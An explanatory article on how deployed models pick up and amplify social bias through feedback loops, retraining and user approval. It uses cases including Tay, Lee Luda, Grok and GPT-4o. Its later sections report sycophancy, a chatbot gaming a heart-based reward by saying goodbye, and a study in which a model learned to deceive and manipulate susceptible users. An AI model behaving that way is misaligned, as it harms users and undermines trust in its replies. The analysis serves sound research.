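# How retrained models absorb and amplify social bias from their own deployment data

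## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own effects

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to recorded examples, a process called *training*, so that it gives useful answers in new cases. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, news sites to choose what to display, and some police forces to decide where to patrol. The recorded answer that the model should predict, such as a repaid loan, a click or an arrest, is the *label*.

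Operators retrain most models after deployment because markets, language and habits change. *Retraining* means fitting a model again, or continuing its training, on newer records. Many of these records date from when the model was already in use. Such *deployment data* include people's responses to the model and the outcomes of decisions based on it, and both can carry social bias, meaning a systematic and unfair disadvantage to some group. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. The problem is harder to notice in lending, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's output changes the data on which it later runs or trains.

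The idea that a computer system can become biased in use, not only in design, goes back at least to 1996, when the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, summarises their three categories. Preexisting bias enters the software from institutions and attitudes. Technical bias comes from the design, for instance from the need to turn human qualities into numbers. *Emergent bias* appears only once real people use the system, typically because the users or their values have changed. The report's example is American educational software that rewards competitive play, which disadvantages students from more cooperative cultures.

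The software in that example stayed the same while its users changed. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) extends the concept of emergent bias to systems that learn, treating it as a feedback phenomenon in which clicks, likes or arrest records are used to update the model. Friedman and colleagues expected designers to discover emergent bias after a first release and repair it in later ones, but with retraining, a later release may be where the model acquires the bias.

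### One loan model through a full cycle

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it trains a model on records of past borrowers. Each record pairs measured *features*, such as income and credit score, with a label for whether the borrower repaid. The trained model uses an applicant's features to estimate the probability of repayment. If the estimate for a new applicant is 0.72 and the bank's threshold is 0.70, the bank lends. Most automated decisions share this structure of features, prediction, threshold and decision, according to Baumann (2025) in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Once the bank learns whether the borrower repaid, it adds the features and label to its records and retrains the model.

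Suppose 1,000 people apply and the bank approves 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. The file gains 600 labelled records. The 400 refusals add none, because the bank can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid. If the first model scored the residents of one district too low, few of them will be among the 600, so retraining will have little evidence to correct the mistake.

The bank could instead train its model once and freeze it. Any error would then persist in every decision, but it would not be passed on to a new version. A frozen model's decisions can still affect its later inputs, though. If it approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the default lowers the credit score that the model uses when the borrower applies again.

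Or the bank could retrain on outcomes that it would see regardless of its decisions. For example, a credit bureau might report whether each applicant, approved or refused, had paid a household bill. If receiving the loan did not affect whether they paid, the bank's training data would keep growing, but its decisions would not affect what was added. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this an open-loop system with memory. The model can still learn prejudice reflected in the records, but its own mistakes do not affect the data used to retrain it.

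### Five routes from a decision back to the model

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops by which part of the process the decision changes. Their scheme depends on distinguishing a person's actual quality, such as the ability to repay a loan, from the features and labels used as proxies for it.

Two of the loops change who is in the data. In a *sampling* loop, the decision affects who turns up. Speech recognisers that misunderstand non-native speakers drive some of them away, the next version trains mostly on native speakers, and accuracy for non-native speakers falls further. In a *model* loop, people turn up but the decision controls which of their records enter the training set, as with the bank's 600 borrowers and 400 refusals. Both loops can produce *representation bias*, where the data under-represent part of the population. In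 the model loop, if the bank tests its new model on records from the same file, the test also omits the people it refused.

Two other loops change what the data record about a person. A *feature* loop changes a recorded attribute, such as a credit score. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, whether or not the borrower's underlying ability to repay has changed. An *outcome* loop changes the outcome before it is recorded as a label. For example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. Theorists study such cases as *performative prediction*. The danger in both loops is *measurement bias*, where the recorded proxy tracks the real quality less closely for some people or groups than for others.

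The remaining route is the *individual* loop, in which the decision changes the person, as when a steady supply of recommended articles shifts a reader's political opinions. This can contribute to *historical bias*, where the data accurately describe a world already shaped by earlier unfair treatment.

One lending decision can set off all five feedback loops at once. It can change a person's finances, their credit score, their odds of repayment, the training data and other people's willingness to apply.

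Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on a platform with 1,000 users and a single item to recommend. Each user had a true interest in the item between 0 and 1. The model estimated that interest from past clicks, and the platform showed the item to users whose estimate exceeded 0.5. The researchers retrained the model after every round. True interest averaged 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, except in the feature-loop run, where it averaged 0.5 in both groups.

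| Loop | Rule in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who do not get the item leave | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 in 10,000 steps, and stayed there |
| Individual | Seeing the item raises interest; not seeing it lowers interest | Interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened |
| Feature | New clicks update a measure that starts 0.2 too low for group 2 | The underestimate had gone by 50,000 steps |
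| Model | Only users who get the item add training records | Prediction error vanished quickly for group 1, much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | Showing the item makes a click 20% likelier; withholding it makes a click 20% less likely | Estimates settled about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |

The groups in the sampling run began almost equal in number, so the loop caused group 2's collapse, not an earlier shortage. Members of group 2 were less interested on average, so more of them left. The simulation replaced each person who left with a newcomer, whose chance of belonging to group 1 equalled that group's current share of the platform.

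The feature loop had the opposite effect because the new clicks carried accurate information about interest, which gradually replaced the bad starting measure. Group 2 recovered in the model-loop run for a similar reason. A few of its members scored above the threshold by chance, saw the item, and supplied the records the model lacked. Whether a loop increases or reduces bias therefore depends largely on whether it keeps receiving new evidence from outside the model's own assumptions. The platform is invented, with hand-picked rules and only one loop running at a time, so the numbers illustrate mechanisms but don't measure the size of the effect in any real service.

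### Absorbing a bias and amplifying it

A model *absorbs* bias when it picks up a bias already present in people's behaviour or records, at about the same strength. It *amplifies* bias when it ends up with a larger gap between groups than exists in the starting data or the world. The difference matters for deciding who or what is to blame and how to fix the bias. Subtracting the original gap from the model's final gap gives the amount of amplification.

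Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied software that marks school science answers, and compared pupils who were still learning English with the rest. Their measure is

amplification = gap in the model's predictions − gap in the data.

A result above zero means the model has widened the gap, a result near zero means it has preserved the gap, and a result below zero means it has narrowed or reversed the gap. Suppose human markers give high scores to 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. A model that also gives high scores to 60% and 50% has absorbed the gap. A model that gives them to 62% and 45% has a gap of 17 points, so it has amplified the gap by 7 points.

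The model's errors can produce the same 7-point difference. Suppose it wrongly promotes 5% of all answers in group A and wrongly demotes 3%, a net gain of 2 points. In group B it wrongly promotes 3% and wrongly demotes 8%, a net loss of 5 points, which puts the groups 7 points apart.

A model can amplify a bias without a feedback loop. In Wang and colleagues' data, only about 3.76% of the English learners' responses were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all responses. Ordinary training minimises average error, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of the examples. The model therefore learns what a good answer looks like mostly from fluent speakers, and tends to mark down good answers written in a different style. Conversely, a loop can pass a bias from one version to the next without amplifying it.

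*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) presents a toy model of repeated amplification in which each retraining multiplies the gap by a rate β. If β is 1.2, a 10-point gap grows to 12 points after one retraining, 14.4 after two and 24.9 after five. If β is 1, the gap stays at 10, and if β is 0.8, it shrinks to 3.3 after five retrainings.

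Earlier work found that models amplify the biases in their training data, but Bohdal and colleagues seem too quick to infer from this that β will exceed 1 as a rule. A gap between two percentages cannot pass 100 points, so a constant β above 1 cannot hold indefinitely, and Pagan and colleagues' simulated loops tended to settle at stable levels. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested repeated training directly and found that when language models learned by imitating the previous generation's text, traits usually did not grow. Where they did, a different random seed generally removed the growth. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that changes nothing further when repeated.) Under preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the pressure on a trait could compound from cycle to cycle, but the growth vanished when each cycle restarted from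 the initial model. These were traits of a model's writing, not gaps in lending or policing, so the results are evidence against automatic growth but cannot be used to estimate β for a bank.

To find out which is happening, an evaluator has to track one gap, defined the same way each time, over successive retrainings and compare it with a reference that does not change with the model. If each new version of the bank's model reproduces its latest data perfectly, while higher interest charges widen the real repayment gap by 2 points between rounds, the gap in the data goes from 10 points to 12, 14, 16, 18 and then 20. Every version shows zero amplification compared with its latest data, even though the gap has doubled from the original 10 points by the fifth retraining. In Pagan and colleagues' outcome loop, the model's estimates likewise came to match the recorded clicks while drifting away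 from what users actually wanted.

Pagan and colleagues could check against true interest because they had set it themselves in a simulation. Outside a simulation, the evaluator needs a substitute, such as a fixed test set or a sample of cases whose outcomes were recorded regardless of the model's decisions. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) shows one way to evaluate language models trained on synthetic text. It reports gender gaps for each profession at each iteration, including the *equal opportunity gap*, the difference between groups in how often a model correctly identifies the true cases. It also reports results for a baseline model that received further training on human text alone, which helps separate the effect of synthetic data from the effect of more training. A fixed reference can become outdated if the groups' circumstances change for reasons unrelated to the model,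 and only a new, independently collected sample can show that change.

### When a gap counts as discrimination

Calling a measured gap discrimination requires a judgement beyond the measurement itself. Friedman and colleagues count a system as biased only if it systematically disadvantages certain people and does so unfairly, by denying them a good or imposing a harm on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A single arbitrary refusal of a qualified applicant is not bias under this definition because it isn't systematic, and neither is a consistent error that leads to no unfair outcome.

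Baumann recounts a health-care case that meets both conditions. A widely used algorithm for finding patients with high needs used past health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. As a result, fewer Black patients received the support they needed. The pattern was systematic, and cost was a poor reason to deny patients a real benefit.

Lending is a harder case because a gap in approvals may follow a real gap in repayment, which lets the bank say that its grounds are relevant. But if earlier refusals or more expensive loans helped to create the repayment gap, an accurate model perpetuates past unfairness. The statistics alone may not reveal this. Dobbe and colleagues point out that situations with completely different fairness interpretations can produce identical figures at a single moment, so a causal account is needed to tell them apart. Equal approval rates do not prove that a lender is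 fair either, since it may be refusing the better-qualified applicants in one group. If a model amplifies a gap, the lender cannot use the real difference between the groups to justify the part of the gap that exceeds it.

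## Tay and other chatbots that users taught

Microsoft's Tay is the standard example of bias entering a chatbot through deployment data. The public evidence only partly supports the usual account, that Twitter users taught it racism in under a day. Many of Tay's worst posts were text that users had told it to repeat word for word, which requires no learning, and nobody outside Microsoft has shown that the model itself changed while it was online.

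### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to support its research on conversation. Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China, according to the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and the company wanted to know whether a similar bot would appeal to people in a very different culture. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016), published on launch day, reported that Microsoft had made Tay from anonymised public data and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

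Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 am on Wednesday 23 March 2016, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. Around 2 pm Eastern time, someone mentioned the bot on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The thread drew 315 replies. Users of the board sent Tay messages about Hitler and about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in gaming, and posted screenshots of its replies.

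Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published the best reconstruction of the next few hours on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He dates the first 4chan thread to 11:00 am, which matches the 2 pm report if his times are Pacific. He found that for most of the day the forum's users provoked Tay more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Then, at about 7:50 pm Eastern, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. By then Tay had been online for more than eleven hours, and it went offline a little over four hours later.

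BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay declined to comment on such matters, but the user then switched to the "repeat after me" game and got the remark. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and wrote a caption over it, and people abused this by sending it pictures of Hitler.

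By the end of the evening Tay's posts included Holocaust denial, praise for Hitler, a call for race war and personal abuse of women whom Gamergate supporters had already harassed. Just past midnight it posted a sign-off about needing sleep. It had sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, which was too fast for any team to read them all before they went out.

Microsoft had taken some precautions. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner in a police chokehold. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay also had filters for vulgarity. On 24 March Microsoft began deleting the offensive tweets. It said in a statement that Tay was a machine-learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

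Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, posted the company's apology on 25 March. He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", that Microsoft had made a critical oversight for this specific attack, and that it took full responsibility. He did not identify the vulnerability. Five days later, Microsoft switched Tay back on by mistake, and the account sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them the same request to slow down, before the company took it offline again.

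### Four ways a chatbot comes to repeat abuse

Suppose a user, Ann, sends a chatbot the sentence "Martians are thieves", and the bot later posts something insulting about Martians. This could happen in at least four ways, which leave the bot in different states.

In the first case, Ann tells the bot to repeat the sentence, and a fixed rule copies her text into the reply. Unless the software also saves the text for later use, her request won't change the answer the next person gets when they ask about Martians.

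In the second case, the insult was in the bot's original *corpus*, the text its developers built it from, and Ann's question only brings it out. The bot was just as biased before she asked, although nobody may have noticed.

The third way is for the bot to reuse earlier conversation. It saves Ann's sentence, and when Bob asks about Martians, it finds the sentence and uses it in the reply. This changes only the text the model draws on, so the model doesn't need retraining.

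The fourth is the only one in which the developer retrains the model on Ann's conversation, which changes its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. Bob might then get an insult that nobody typed, such as advice never to lend money to a Martian.

| Route | What changes for the next user | Evidence that would point to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo on command | Nothing | The command comes just before the post | Remove the command |
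| Original corpus | Nothing | The same words, or the same prejudice, predate launch | Clean the corpus and train again |
| Reuse of conversation | The store of text behind the replies | One user's new phrase turns up in replies to others | Delete the stored text |
| Retraining | The model's parameters | A saved early copy and a later copy answer the same questions differently | Restore the early copy, or retrain without the text |

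The third and fourth routes are full feedback loops if the bot's replies also influence what people send it next. Tay's replies did, because screenshots of its offensive posts attracted more users who wanted to produce their own.

### Which routes Tay took

The evidence for echoing is strong. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that a search of Tay's tweets found many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. Davi Ottenheimer, who spotted the command early, goes further in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), saying that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. He explains that so many people believed otherwise because users took screenshots of only the last step, which made the bot appear to be speaking for itself.

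Ottenheimer doesn't explain how he classified the tweets, and he described the examples he published as a small, non-random sample. His claim that every objectionable statement began with the command is too strong, because The Verge found hostile comments about the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner that nobody had asked Tay to repeat.

The best-known exception is a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais. In the middle of an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether Gervais was an atheist. Without being told to repeat anything, Tay answered that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The reply doesn't show where the words came from, though it is often cited as proof that Tay had learned from the day's abuse. Thomas reads it as typical of software that assembles sentences from a large body of text. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often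 occur together in online arguments about religion, and on this reading the program had put Gervais into a sentence pattern where he didn't belong. Thomas suggests that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, the same pattern might have produced a harmless sentence about Jesus.

Knowing when Tay sent the Gervais reply would help settle this, because the day's trolling could hardly explain a reply sent in the morning, before 4chan had noticed the bot. The published copy gives the date, 23 March, but not the time.

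Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were probably near-exact repeats of older text from the original corpus, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. His only example is one of Tay's wittier replies, which duplicated a message someone else had posted a month earlier. This establishes that Tay could reproduce old messages whole, but his claim about most replies is a guess. Microsoft had described its public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", but the filtering didn't stop Tay from discussing Hitler.

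Tay's inconsistency fits this explanation too. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer, and also posted "i love feminism now". A program that draws on a mixed collection of other people's opinions would produce that sort of contradiction. If Tay had been steadily absorbing abuse, it should have become more hostile as the day went on, including towards people who asked it neutral questions. This would be fairly simple to check with a complete, time-stamped archive of the 96,000 tweets, but Microsoft deleted many of the relevant ones.

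The claim that Tay reused what the trolls had taught it has much weaker support. Thomas first wrote that text inserted with "repeat after me" entered Tay's language system, where it became available for later conversations and further trolling reinforced it. He withdrew this in an update to the same post, because he had searched and found no evidence that Tay used the inserted text again. Know Your Meme says that Tay began to raise the 4chan users' themes with people who had not mentioned them, but it gives no example that can be traced from one user to another. Tay's recorded conversations are also poor evidence, because Microsoft said the recordings were for tailoring replies to specific people. One user's insults might therefore have affected only what Tay later said to that user.

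This kind of reuse does happen in other bots. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. The developer went through the logs and traced its hostility towards Asians to a single vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and over several months of other conversations the racism became less frequent but did not disappear. Nobody has published a comparable trace for Tay.

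The remaining possibility is that Tay was retrained on its conversations with users. Microsoft's publicity encouraged this belief by saying that Tay became smarter the more people talked to it, and the company's statement of 24 March also said that Tay was learning. A later guide to machine-learning security on Microsoft's website calls the incident an early example of *data poisoning*, which means tampering with the data that a model uses, and says that the model used Twitter interactions to learn and respond. Microsoft is in a position to know, but "learn" could cover anything from saving a user's name to adjusting millions of parameters, and the company has never said which it meant. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine and not AI. If that is right, Tay stored whatever it picked up from users as text, and its parameters may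 not have changed as a result.

Thomas's explanation also has a gap. He believes that "repeat after me" was a leftover rule that software testers should have caught, and that this was the vulnerability Lee mentioned in his apology. This fits the facts better than any other public account. In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traces the rule to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that works from hand-written patterns and replies. But when he tried ALICE, it answered "repeat after me" with three dots, and echoed him when he used "repeat this" instead. So the rule may have come from ALICE or a modified version of it, or a Microsoft developer may have written it from scratch. Thomas says that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and might be wrong.

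On balance, echoing explains many of the worst posts, and the original corpus is the most likely source of at least some of the rest. Retraining and the reuse of one user's text in replies to others remain possible, but no public case demonstrates either. To confirm or rule out either one, an investigator would need the corpus, the stored conversations, and copies of the model from the morning and from midnight. Asking both copies the same neutral questions would show whether the parameters had changed in a way that affected the answers.

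None of this excuses the users or Microsoft. A bot that publishes any sentence on request, under its own name and to tens of thousands of followers, does harm whether or not it learns. But although Tay shows how easily hostile people can control a system's output, it provides very little evidence about how fast prejudice can build up inside a retrained model.

### SimSimi, Lee Luda and Grok

Other chatbots give clearer examples of the routes that are hard to establish for Tay.

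SimSimi, a South Korean app that dates from 2002, lets its users teach it directly. A user enters a message and a reply, and the app can then give that reply to anyone who sends the message. The software reuses what people type without having to infer anything. In 2017 schools and police in Ireland warned parents that children were entering classmates' names and teaching the app to answer with insults. A child who typed in their own name could then read what others had written, and it would appear to be the app's own opinion. The company suspended the service in Ireland. Such a system is as biased as its users make it, and a moderator can delete a bad entry without affecting the rest.

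Another South Korean company, Scatter Lab, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Within about three weeks the chatbot had attracted hundreds of thousands of users and had made hateful remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended it in January 2021. As with Tay, many users had set out to provoke the bot. Those hostile conversations cannot have been the main source of its remarks, however, because before the suspension the chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, had written that the company was still preparing to train Luda on them, to teach it to answer them better.

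South Korea's privacy regulator, which fined Scatter Lab in April 2021, described where the company's chatbot Luda got its replies. Scatter Lab had taken about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people who had used its other apps, including one that analysed couples' private chats for signs of affection. Luda chose its replies from about 100 million of these messages, all written by women in their twenties. The people whose messages supplied the prejudice had been talking to partners and friends and didn't know they were teaching a chatbot, so a filter for hostile users would not have flagged them.

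In the third case, a chatbot produced extremist posts without a bad corpus or any new training. On 8 July 2025 Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code that feeds the model, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, Grok had again been running on old instructions to be unafraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones.

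A language model of this kind receives its instructions and the surrounding conversation as one text, which it continues. If the instructions are to match the tone of a thread and the thread is antisemitic, an antisemitic reply is one way to follow them. xAI fixed the fault by removing the code. The company has an interest in how the fault is explained, and the same instructions might have had a milder effect on a model trained differently. But if the parameters stayed the same throughout, as xAI says, the change in behaviour must have come from the text the model received.

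On 15 July xAI acknowledged a problem with the new version, Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, the model, having none, searched the internet, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. In this small feedback loop, earlier output became input to a later model without any retraining. Deleting the bad instructions could not prevent this, because the posts and the news coverage had already spread across the web. If a company trains its next model on the same web pages, the episode can end up in that model's parameters too.

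These cases also show why "the users taught it" is a poor guide to who is responsible. SimSimi's users taught it on purpose. Luda's source material came from people who didn't know it was being used, and the decisive step was the company's decision to put their private messages into a public product. With Grok, X users wrote the extremist posts, but xAI wrote the instruction to match their tone.

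### Keeping hostile teachers out

Microsoft launched Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, and described it to Fortune (2016) as part of its research on new conversation models. Zo avoided Tay's problem mostly by refusing to discuss certain subjects. In Quartz in 2018, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported that Zo responded with sympathy when she told it she was being bullied, but said it had no interest in talking about religion when she wrote that she was being bullied for being Muslim. A block on certain words can't distinguish an attack on a group from a member of that group asking for help, so it gives worse service to the people it should protect.

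A developer who wants a chatbot to improve through conversation has to be more selective. Meta faced this problem with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to the American public in August 2022. Users could mark a reply as bad and explain why, and Meta planned to train later versions on that feedback. Within days, journalists found the bot repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories. Because Meta collected the conversations before training on them, it at least had time to decide whose feedback to trust.

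In *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta built a test called SafetyMix, in which a model must learn to distinguish safe from toxic language although some of the users supplying the examples are trolls. They compared methods that judge each example separately with methods that judge each user by all of that user's examples. The user-level methods worked best across a variety of conditions, and the team got similar results on real conversations from a deployed bot.

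The advantage comes from pooling weak evidence. Suppose that users label messages as safe or toxic, and that a checking model, trained on other users' labels, also classifies each message. Its results conflict with 20% of the labels from helpful users, who make mistakes or meet hard cases, and with 70% of those from trolls. If the developer discards every label that conflicts with the model's result, the dataset loses 20% of the helpful users' labels and still contains 30% of the trolls' labels.

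Now suppose that each user has labelled ten messages, and that the developer removes anyone with five or more disputed labels. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of exactly *k* disputes in ten follows the binomial formula

P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where *p* is the rate of disagreement and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* labels out of ten. Adding up the chances from five to ten gives 3.3% for a helpful user and 95.3% for a troll. The checking model is no more accurate than before, but the developer now loses about one helper in 30 and keeps about one troll in 21.

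Trolls can defeat this filter by opening a new account for every message, so that no history builds up, or by labelling honestly except on the subject they care about. In a public launch like Tay's, where thousands of newcomers arrive within a few hours, the filter has little history to judge them by. It also protects only against what a chatbot learns from users, so it would not have prevented the output that came from "repeat after me" or from Grok's instructions.

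The method has a deeper limitation when prejudice is common and the people who hold it are not hostile, because the checking model learns what is normal from the users. Suppose that 70% of users see nothing wrong with a stereotype about a minority and label it safe in good faith. The other 30%, including most members of the minority, label it toxic. The checker learns the majority's view, so although it still disputes 20% of everybody's labels on ordinary messages, it disputes 80% of the objectors' labels on messages with the stereotype. If four of each user's ten messages contain the stereotype, the rule that caught the trolls now removes about 46% of the objectors and only 3% of the other users. The objectors' share of the remaining users falls from 30% to about 19%.

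The filter has then made the deployment data more biased than the people who produced it, even before any retraining. It amplifies bias because it counts disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith. A higher threshold would remove fewer objectors but let more trolls through. The numbers here are invented.

The developer can reduce the problem by training the checker on separately collected labels from people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, including members of the groups concerned, so that its verdicts no longer depend on whoever happens to use the product. The developer then has to decide in advance whose judgement should count when reasonable people disagree about what is offensive, and can't settle that by counting disputed labels. Without such a checker, much of Lee Luda's source material would pass, because most of it came from ordinary people in friendly conversation,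 with no pattern of hostile behaviour for a filter to find.

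## Language models retrained on users' approval

A developer can also leave users' messages out of the training data and train the model only on whether people liked its replies. This keeps out text like the abuse that Twitter users sent to Tay, but it trains the model to give replies that people like, and people sometimes like a reply for bad reasons.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements as a score. They then adjust the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

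Companies have mostly paid annotators for these judgements, but users supply them for free when they press a thumbs-up button, keep an edit or accept a suggestion.

### From a keypress to the next model

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

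0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gains 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training lets the model's output vary at random, then makes suggestions that earned high scores more likely and the others less likely. Cursor has to collect new user responses after each update, because the old ones were to suggestions from the previous version. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

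The keypress is the reward, so this loop needs no reward model, but someone still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building an open-source version of the same loop, logs a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. This rule could count slow readers, or people who use screen readers, as rejecting suggestions they were still considering.

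Chatbots get clear reactions much less often. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users can leave on its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team assembled a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each prompt, and the update favoured the one with the best score. The training also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

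When Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1, the rate of hearts in a live test rose by 9.7%, and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The replies became more cheerful, and the share containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to raise the predicted score. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn.

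Cursor has the fastest published cycle. In 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day, and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that Cursor could release an improved version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. When they tested one such improvement on live users, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

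Most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model only every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and user ratings were only one influence on them. Meta's team needed one or two days of computing for each round of training.

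### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Within days OpenAI published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

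In its second post-mortem, of 2 May, OpenAI explained how this had happened. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

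An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds the ratings at a weight of 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or separately measured how much the ratings contributed.

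OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because a small group of users who had tried the update liked it. That trial was a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had been trained to win the same kind of approval, so flattery could improve the trial's results too.

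By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either post-mortem that it would stop training on users' ratings.

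The episode shows that a model can learn quickly from users' approval, with bad results. It is not evidence of discrimination between groups, because the post-mortems describe flattery towards users in general and contain no comparison by race, gender or any other characteristic.

### Singling out susceptible users

A model trained on approval could also learn to behave badly towards only some people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the model on the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then repeated the process.

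When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In one simulated therapy conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The researchers then had only some of the users reward harmful replies, and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

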